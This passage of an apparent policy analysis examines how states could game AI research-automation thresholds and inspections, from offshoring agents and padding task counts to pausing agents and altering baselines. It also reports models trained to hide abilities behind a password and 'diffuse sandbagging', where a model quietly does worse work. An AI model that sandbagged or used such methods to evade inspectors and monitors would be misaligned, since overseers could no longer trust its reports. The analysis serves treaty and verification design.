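For years, American export controls covered chips that companies shipped but did not clearly cover chips that they rented out. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to restricted chips. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent such chips in an overseas datacentre. The House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January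 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, objected that the Senate version defined cloud services too narrowly. At the end of July, the bill was still before Congress and remote access remained lawful, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The datacentre's operator also needs a licence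 if it starts serving such customers later. Datacentres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

Congress may still go further. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

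The BIS rule is aimed mainly at large training and deployment, and a research workload could fall below its limit. The rule counts computing as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. If each of the 50,000 offshore tasks needed one chip for an hour, about 300 chips would be enough. The workload would reach the limit only if the average task took more than two and a half chip-hours. Managers who needed more computing could use several datacentres, although the rule adds together sites that share resources over a network.

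### Data embassies

Some countries promise not to interfere with a foreign state's data stored on their territory. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on a "data embassy", a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg datacentre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted copies of its public registers that would survive an attack or an invasion.

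In 2018, Bahrain passed a law that puts foreign customers' data in its datacentres under the law of the customer's own state. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let foreign governments have entire datacentres in the kingdom under their own law, and let cloud operators offer customers a similar arrangement.

These laws serve ordinary purposes, and none concerns research agents. But a state that put its agents in a data embassy could refuse to admit inspectors, and the host could truthfully say that it had no power to let them in. The state could hardly deny that the agents were its own, however, after insisting that its law applied to them. A treaty could count everything in a data embassy towards the state whose law governs it. Negotiators would have to write this into the treaty explicitly, because an embassy legally remains the host's territory despite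 its immunities, and a rule about work done "in" a country would count the agents as the host's.

### Germany's submarines, pilots and tanks

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines, tanks or a military air force. Under Article 191, building or acquiring a submarine "shall be forbidden in Germany". In 1922, German shipyards, including Krupp's Germaniawerft in Kiel, set up a design company in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), with secret support from the German navy.

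IvS employed German engineers and sold their designs to foreign navies. A yard in Rotterdam built two submarines for Turkey, and yards in Finland and Spain built others. German crews took part in the trials, so the German navy learned how the designs performed at sea while it had no submarines of its own. A small boat built in Turku, later named *Vesikko*, was the prototype for Germany's Type II. The first Type II, *U-1*, entered service on 29 June 1935, eleven days after Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines again. This was possible because the design was ready and workers in Kiel had already been preparing parts.

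From 1925 to 1933, the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, with 50 fighters it had bought covertly from the Dutch manufacturer Fokker. Historians usually estimate that about 120 fighter pilots trained there. A tank school near Kazan, called Kama, opened its courses in 1929 and trained only a few dozen German officers, but German companies also tested prototype tanks there, which their documents called "tractors". In exchange, the Red Army got training and a close look at German technology.

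The wording of the Treaty of Versailles covered the schools. Article 179 forbade Germany to send military missions abroad and required it to stop its citizens from giving military instruction in other countries. But these rules were hard to enforce abroad. The Allies' control commission could inspect factories and barracks in Germany, but it had no right to visit Lipetsk or The Hague, and neither the Netherlands nor the Soviet Union had signed the treaty.

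The secret came out on 3 December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* described military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union, including an aircraft factory that the German firm Junkers had run near Moscow. Two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced the cooperation in the German parliament, and the cabinet lost a vote of confidence the next day. The Allies had agreed that same month to withdraw their inspectors, and they did so at the end of January 1927. In 1931 the editor Carl von Ossietzky was sentenced to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets, because his magazine had published an article hinting at secret air activity abroad. The schools stayed open until 1933, when Hitler's government closed them because it had turned against the Soviet Union, not because a foreign power forced it to.

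The numbers were small compared with the forces Germany built afterwards. Germany mainly gained time, because it began rearming with tested designs and experienced instructors. Offshore agents could give a state more than a head start, because they would do the research at full scale and send the results home every day.

### Counting by who directs the work

The Allies could have closed the submarine loophole by forbidding Germany to design submarines or direct their construction anywhere. Under a similar clause for research agents, the 50,000 offshore tasks would count toward the total for the country whose people direct them, and the reading would return to 97%.

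The BIS rule already does something like this for chips by following the customer's headquarters, but it favours American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. China would hardly accept a treaty that counted its companies' agents in Malaysia but not OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi.

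A state can also disguise who the customer is. In the Malaysian case, the engineers' employer had registered a local company with three Malaysian directors, according to the Wall Street Journal. Ownership tests can miss such a company. Inspectors would have to find out who chose the experiments, as with contractors at home, and also who held the keys to the weights.

### Checks by cloud providers

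Cloud providers are well placed to answer some of these questions, because they know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. BIS now expects datacentres to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the final recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access.

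A provider loses money when it turns a large customer away, so it has a reason not to look too closely. American export law partly addresses this by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, but IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the reporting as voluntary. A determined state can also build its own datacentre abroad, in which case it would be the provider responsible for checking its own use.

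### Checks on where chips are

Another proposal is to verify each chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. In practice the limit is about 1,000 kilometres, because light is slower in optical fibre. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

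The Chip Security Act, one of the bills under consideration for the defence bill in November, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are through signals of this kind, site inspections or company statements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposes the bill, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff saying in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

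Location checks address chip smuggling, so even if they work perfectly, they won't prevent offshoring, which requires no smuggling. A chip that never leaves Malaysia will pass every check while someone in another country uses it to run agents. The checks can still give inspectors a reliable list of sites to visit, at least for chips that have the feature. A state that makes its own chips could leave the feature out.

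### Duties on host countries

Only the host country can give inspectors access to a site on its territory that a foreign state owns. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships, and ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Running research agents does not violate another state's rights unless a treaty creates such rights. A treaty could require each host to register large datacentres, find out who directs the work in them, admit inspectors and cut off any site that refuses inspection.

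*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stricter rules as part of a general halt to dangerous AI development. Governments would locate chips by tracking supply chains, monitoring power use, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The 300 chips in the earlier example would be almost 19 times that limit. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, since development would otherwise continue wherever the rules didn't apply. They think the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail.

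That is plausible if the two countries lead the effort together. It is much less plausible if one of them is the state moving its agents, because a small host may depend on that state for trade or protection. The United States is relying on threats for now. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion of its rule could face import restrictions and tighter limits on chip purchases. Such threats work best on countries that want American chips.

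### Why a site abroad is easier to expose

Moving agents abroad takes them out of the domestic count but exposes them to foreign observers. The host government knows how much electricity the site uses, who applied for the building permits and what passed through customs. Local staff can talk to journalists. If the host government is friendly with a rival of the home country, the host's intelligence service may share this information with that rival.

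American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips on a large scale, of passing chips to China. The company denies this and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it over six months and found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes continuing doubts about whether the company is a front for the Chinese government. American officials could not have inspected a datacentre in China in this way. But even six months of inspections did not settle who controls Megaspeed, which an inspector looking for research agents would need to know.

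A rival that finds an offshore site could sabotage it, but it could also ask the host country to shut it down or offer the country something in return for doing so. Distance may not protect the site from attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. But attacking a neutral host is a serious step, so some states might put agents abroad partly because a rival would hesitate to strike there.

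The safest host for a determined state is a country that distrusts the same rivals, as the Soviet Union did in the 1920s. Such a country has little reason to inform on the state, but it may also struggle to buy advanced chips, in which case the state would have to supply them.

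## Changing the baseline, the tests or the timing

A programme's reading also depends on what inspectors compare the programme with, which systems they test and when they arrive. A state that controls those choices can lower the reading without changing what its agents do or falsifying its records.

### Padding the total with human work

In the invented programme, adding 2,106 human tasks a week lowers the agents' share from 97% to just under 95%. If each task takes two hours, the managers need about 105 full-time staff to do the 4,212 hours of extra work a week. These staff could label data, summarise papers or repeat old experiments by hand.

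Nominal sign-off takes much less work than padding. Two people spending two minutes on each signature could supply the 2,001 approvals needed for the same effect. But padding is easier to defend to an inspector, because people really did the work.

Padding costs more as the agents' output rises. If the agents doubled their work to 194,000 tasks, the managers would need 7,211 extra human tasks a week and about 360 staff to do them. They could avoid hiring by changing the size of a task. With the agents still at 97,000 tasks, recording each of the original 3,000 human tasks as two would lower the reading to 94.2%.

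An inspector can detect padding by checking the number of agent tasks as well as the share, because padding leaves the number at 97,000. The records of headcount and researchers' time that Chan and colleagues propose would also help. A hundred new employees whose work never leads to a new experiment should be fairly easy to notice.

### Old task lists and moving baselines

Research changes as agents take over more of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may move towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. Agents also take on jobs that hardly existed before, such as writing instructions for other agents.

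Suppose a treaty counts only the kinds of task that negotiators listed when they signed it, and two years later 45,000 of the agents' weekly tasks are of newer kinds. If all the human tasks are still on the list, 52,000 of the 55,000 tasks counted are automated, or 94.5%. A state could cause this by blocking every update to the list, and could say it wants stable rules. This doesn't always work, because an old list may overstate automation if people have also moved to new kinds of work.

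Thresholds based on the speed of progress depend on which period counts as normal. Suppose AI progress becomes 40% faster every year. If a treaty compares each year with the one before, the measured pace is always 1.4 times normal and never reaches a threshold of twice normal, even though progress after three years is 2.7 times as fast as it was at the start.

Governments have bargained over baselines before. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most countries' greenhouse gas emissions against 1990, but let countries that were leaving central planning choose another period. Poland chose 1988 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987, both periods before much of their heavy industry collapsed. By the time the protocol took effect, both countries' emissions were well below their baselines. They had chosen these baselines openly and had a fair argument that 1990 was not a normal year for them.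 A state negotiating an AI treaty would also have fair arguments for the baseline it preferred.

### How AI companies word their own thresholds

The largest AI companies have written research automation thresholds into their safety policies. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

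| Company | Full automation | Acceleration | What counts as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI help |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist agent | One model generation's progress in a fifth of the normal time, for several months | 2024 |
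| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than normal, for example twice as fast | 2020–2024 |

If AI tripled a company's normal pace of progress, the company would be over Anthropic's and Google's thresholds but under OpenAI's upper one. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, again compared with 2024.

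Doubling the rate of progress means more than doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic has revised its threshold repeatedly and records the revisions in a public change log. In October 2024 it added its first threshold for AI research and replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration.

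The entry-level threshold has since disappeared. A February 2026 rewrite referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July version no longer names any years. It also settles a question raised in discussion. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stayed constant or fell.

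That makes sense for a rule meant to catch runaway self-improvement, which is how Anthropic describes it. But in a treaty, the same clause would exempt a heavily automated programme that was short of chips, as long as its agents only made up for the shortage. The programme could cross the threshold very quickly once the chips arrived.

Revisions don't always loosen a threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as its example, and the 2025 version gives a twofold speed-up in AI progress as a whole. Because these are different quantities, outsiders can't say exactly how far the threshold moved.

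### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 met its entry-level threshold. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, scoring too high for them to rule this out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The survey asked whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It reported that each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count of yes answers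 was 0 out of 16.

METR had access to the questions in Anthropic's staff survey and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 2% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question sat in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

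METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR said it was inaccurate to claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, and it expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic had conceded in February that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted to the survey with "Yikes", but thought every other company's system was worse.

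The episode is useful evidence because it can be explained without bad faith. A state that wanted a low reading could copy the survey's features on purpose, and each would look like an ordinary choice by a busy research team. It could also choose who was surveyed. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on power users, while this one deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles. A broader sample may well be more representative, but METR doubts that people can judge the upper limits of a model they haven't used much.

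### What the companies declared in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report called it plausible that the speedup did exceed a factor of two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

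METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate has a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and the disputed figures all fall within it. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with a period before AI helped much, but its staff were already using coding agents during 2025. If those agents had sped up research by then, the comparison the policy requires might give a higher figure.

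Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold met, days after telling prospective investors that it might soon meet it. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the matter, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a table showing which evidence its staff could and could not discuss. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits important information, or if its oversight trust asks for a review. Anthropic invited METR anyway. A state with the same rule could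 avoid review by deciding that it hadn't crossed the threshold.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its research thresholds as "not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". Building one was a long-standing company goal, not a level in its safety framework, so the announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI has crossed its own threshold.

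### Fixing the baseline in advance

Treaty negotiators could prevent much of this by agreeing before signing on a numerical baseline, calculated from data both sides have seen, so that "twice the normal rate" has one meaning. They would still need to revise the tests and task lists, because tests saturate and research changes. The treaty should set review dates in advance so that a state can't ask for a revision just as its measurements approach the threshold.

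At each review, inspectors could apply the old and new task lists to the same weeks, as statistical agencies do with old and new baskets of goods when they update a price index. If the old list gave 97% and the new one 94%, the drop would be due to the change of list. To stop a state from freezing the list, the treaty could count every new kind of agent task until the parties agreed to exclude it.

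### Scoring badly on purpose

Some thresholds depend on tests of what a model can do, and a laboratory can lower a model's score by testing it half-heartedly. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so the result depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as repeated attempts and letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

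A state could also train a model to fail capability tests. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, using software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

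The model might also under-perform without being told to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the threat of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly does worse work than it could. An inspector who saw a low score would therefore have to consider the model's behaviour as well as the state's.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when everyone is honest. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged, based partly on other evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A treaty could reasonably accept a high score as proof of ability but not a low score as proof of inability.

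### Testing the model that does the work

A programme can pass a properly run test by submitting a weaker model. Companies often use new models internally before release, so the public model may not be the one doing the research. Anthropic's policy covers internal models when the company determines that they pose significantly greater risks, and whenever it uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met. Each Anthropic report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, a gap the company introduced to allow for more thorough work. A state could use such a gap to choose a date just before its strongest model went into use.

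Outside testers depend heavily on what the developer gives them. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That was useful for a preliminary assessment with a cooperative company, but a determined state could supply false scores.

Inspectors would do better to start in the datacentre where the research agents run. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and check that it matched the model they tested. They should also test the model with the agents' normal tools, time limits and number of attempts. To uncover abilities that a state had trained a model to hide, they could train it briefly on examples of good work. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good examples were often enough to recover abilities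 locked behind a password. None of this would require taking a copy off the state's premises, but the state would have to let a rival's experts work directly with its best model.

### Pausing agents during an inspection

Research agents are much easier to stop than most things that arms inspectors look for. Suppose inspectors visit the invented programme twice a year and count its tasks for a week. To bring the reading below 95%, the managers need to pause just over 40,000 agent tasks that week, leaving fewer than 57,000. They lose about 1.6% of the half-year's agent work and can make up some of it later.

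Surprise visits help less with AI research than they do elsewhere. At some uranium enrichment plants, international inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. That is too little time to rebuild a hall, but plenty of time to stop software. Surprise still helps because a hurried pause leaves traces, such as half-finished experiments and a sudden drop in electricity use. Managers could hide the drop by giving the chips other work, but they would need to have that work ready at all times.

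Continuous records remove most of the advantage of pausing. The programme could log its agent tasks, staff hours and computing use every week, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each log. Inspectors would later choose which weeks to examine, and the fingerprints would reveal any log that the state had since altered. Because any week might be chosen, managers who wanted to keep the reading low by pausing would have to hold the agents below 57,000 tasks every week, and the programme would then really be less automated. A state could still falsify the logs as it wrote them, but it would have to falsify them every week and keep them consistent with its payroll and electricity use.

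## Which metrics resist gaming and which do not

Some metrics of AI research automation are much harder for a state to fake than others. A rival choosing what to measure can ask how much the state would have to spend to lower a metric without reducing automation, whether anyone can check the metric without the state's help, and how closely it tracks actual automation. Few metrics do well on all three. Chips and electricity use are probably the hardest to hide, for example, but an observer can learn little from a datacentre's power use about whether humans or AI systems do the research there.

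### When gaming pays

A government gains from gaming a threshold when *C* + *qL* < *G*, where *C* is the cost of lowering the reading, *q* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the loss from exposure, and *G* is its gain from continuing research instead of really cutting back.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units of value from continuing and lose 300 if its gaming were exposed, because rivals would sabotage its datacentres. If gaming takes no resources, the state comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. If gaming takes resources worth 40 units, the chance must be below one in five. A metric that takes substantial resources to game can therefore deter a state even if inspectors would probably miss the deception.

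A rival could threaten a harsher response instead. If exposure meant a loss of 600, free gaming would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached one in six. But a harsher response would also do more harm if the rival misread an innocent programme. And no threat would deter a government that values continuing more than it fears exposure. If it expected automated research to bring lasting dominance, it might carry on even if it were sure to be caught, whatever the metric.

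Nobody can observe these quantities well enough to calculate whether a particular state will cheat. The inequality is still useful for comparing metrics, because the choice of metric affects *C* and *q*, while the gain and the loss depend mainly on the countries involved.

Economists have studied a similar problem with borrowers. Some lenders in Kenya judge applicants by how they use their phones, and applicants who know the rule can change their habits to suit it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment there with more than 1,500 people. An app recorded participants' phone use, and the economists paid them to change particular habits to learn how hard each was to fake. Participants found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than the ones they received, which depend on other people. The economists then wrote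 rules that gave less weight to easily faked habits. When participants knew the rules and could earn money by beating them, these rules predicted better than ordinary ones.

By the same logic, a treaty should give little weight to a metric that is easy to game, even if it tracks automation well in laboratories that have no reason to game it. But the Kenyan participants couldn't alter what the app recorded, whereas a state writes its own logs. The economists also learned how hard it was to fake behavior by paying many people to do it, and nobody can run that experiment on governments.

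### Tests that a state can pass by failing

People who design tests usually worry about scores that are too high. Chan and colleagues warn, for instance, that test questions may leak into a model's training data and inflate its results. But a state subject to an automation threshold benefits when its AI scores low, since a low score keeps it in compliance and is easy to produce.

The proposed comparison of AI working alone, people working alone and mixed teams can be gamed. If mixed teams do much better than AI alone, people are presumably still adding something. A state would want that result, and could get it by giving the AI-only group poor tools.

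Inspectors could also run a trial without staff, sending the researchers home for a month and watching whether the agents carry on. If research continued at nearly full speed, that would be strong evidence of automation. If it stopped, the inspectors would have learned almost nothing, because managers can easily cause a stop by setting the agents to wait for an approval that nobody is there to give. The state would lose a month of research, about 8% of a year's work, and could then point to the idle agents as proof that it depends on people.

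Inspectors could reverse the trial by switching off the agents and leaving the researchers at work. The state would then want the research to keep its pace, to show that the programme doesn't depend on agents. To fake this, it would need to run agents secretly or hold back finished results and release them during the trial. The reversed trial also comes close to testing half of the definition by Clymer and colleagues, who ask how much productivity a laboratory would lose by giving up its agents.

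The reversed trial tends to overstate automation, so even an honest state might object to it. A laboratory with modest automation could stall for weeks simply because its staff had got used to their tools. METR (2026) reported in February that its controlled trials with software developers were becoming unreliable, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. A threshold that used the reversed trial would need to allow for a period of adjustment.

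A comprehension audit, in which researchers must explain the work without AI help, also puts the burden of proof on the state. Its staff pass by showing that they understand the research, and refusing to attend counts against them. Bodkin and colleagues see another advantage in the audit's pass-or-fail result, because nobody knows what value of most automation metrics should count as too much.

### Approval records, surveys and major decisions

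Four of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics measure only oversight or the need for it: how often a laboratory's monitoring catches planted sabotage, how models misbehave in tests, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems subvert real research. The other ten relate to the extent of automation. Chan and colleagues designed the metrics to inform companies and governments, not to withstand manipulation by a hostile state, and they recommend using them in combination.

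A permission list records which actions agents may take and what human approval each one needs. Chan and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions easily or treat approval as a formality. A state could quickly rewrite the list so that every important action needed a signature. Outsiders could see the list but not whether anyone followed it, and the agents would go on working as before. Approval logs take slightly more effort to game, because someone has to sign the approvals.

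Surveys are subjective even when everyone is honest. Chan and colleagues note that staff may overrate a new tool, or underrate it once they take it for granted. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's February staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a later survey and suggests that a third party interview employees, managers and leaders instead. Such interviews would help with badly framed questions, but not with staff whose government had told them what to answer.

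Chan and colleagues suggest a survey that deserves more attention. Each time a laboratory makes a major decision, such as launching a training run, the survey would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. This could reveal agents taking over the last human bottleneck, such as setting the direction of research, a change that would barely affect the agents' share of tasks. But only a few people know how a government laboratory makes such decisions, and they are the least likely to talk.

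### Shares of work, time and headcount

The agents' share of tasks depends heavily on what counts as automated. In Anthropic's August data, Claude "leads" 26% of the work. On the same scale, according to Bodkin and colleagues, Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work and does none of it with full autonomy. A laboratory could thus report zero, 26% or more than 90% for the same month. Epoch AI, which devised the scale, adds that future AI might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

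Volume of code can also be gamed. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. A state that wanted a smaller figure could have its agents write more compact code.

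Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers spend their day. A shift from writing code to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would run on the state's computers, and staff could leave an editor open while the agents worked. Another METR researcher tried to estimate time savings by having a language model read transcripts of seven technical staff using agents and judge how long the work would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The researcher had only 34 known answers to check the model's judgements against, and thought the method probably overstated the benefit. A state could cite the same caveats to justify lowering its own figure.

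Falling headcount is a poor guide to automation even when no one is gaming it. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable just before full automation, so a laboratory might keep hiring until late in the process. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's recent speed-up. A state that wanted to keep its headcount up could recruit more people or give technicians the title of researcher, and it could afford the extra wages.

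### Capital share of research spending

As agents replace people, a laboratory should spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research spending as

capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100,

where the total includes labour, computing and other costs.

Suppose the invented programme spends $900 million a year on computing and $100 million on everything else, so its capital share is 90%. If the state owns the datacentre and bills the programme at half price, the computing cost falls to $450 million and the share to 82%. The managers could get the same share by doubling the other spending to $200 million instead. For a private company, either change would mean a real loss to someone. When a state that owns both the laboratory and the datacentre cuts the computing price, it only moves money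 between its own accounts.

The measure can also rise without any automation, for reasons Chan and colleagues mention: larger training runs, changes in chip prices and waste. A laboratory whose researchers write all their code by hand could report 90% because it trains very large models.

### Computing used by research agents

The computing that a laboratory devotes to research agents should track its automation fairly closely, because the agents need chips to run. Unlike a count of automated tasks, this amount doesn't change when a human nominally signs off on the agents' work. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the computing used to serve customers, to separate automation from ordinary growth.

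Thresholds based on training compute can also be gamed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable while using less training compute. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, reuse an older model in training a new one, expand a small model into a larger one, or use more compute each time the model answers. If a rule counted each training run separately, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations and then expand it with another 6 × 10²⁴, keeping each run under the limit while the total exceeded it by 40%.

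A limit on agents' computing could be gamed in similar ways. Developers already train small models to imitate large ones. If a small research agent did the same work on a tenth of the chips, measured computing would fall by 90%. The state would also save money, so the inequality would favour gaming unless exposure were quite likely. Agents can also write ordinary programs that take over the work of launching and sorting experiments, and a log of agents' computing doesn't include those programs.

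Inspectors also need to know which chips the agents use. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label the jobs on a computing cluster and another to sort the agents' logs. Both would use the laboratory's own data. An outside rival would have to rely on signals such as power use.

Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise from power use, because thousands of chips start and stop together. Meta's engineers wrote in 2024 that this could change a datacentre's consumption by tens of megawatts almost instantly while they trained Llama 3. But these swings strain the grid, so operators smooth them, for example by giving idle chips meaningless work. A state that wanted to disguise a training run could use the same methods and claim to be protecting the grid.

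Classification works better with data from inside the building. In 2022 researchers at MIT published labelled logs from a university computing cluster, and existing methods could often use a chip's activity to identify the kind of neural network a job was training. But no one was trying to hide anything, and the jobs differed from each other far more than two copies of the same agent would if one served a customer and the other did research. An outsider with good power data might estimate how much of a site was being used to train models, but the rest could be research agents, chatbots or almost anything else.

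### METR's assessment of Anthropic

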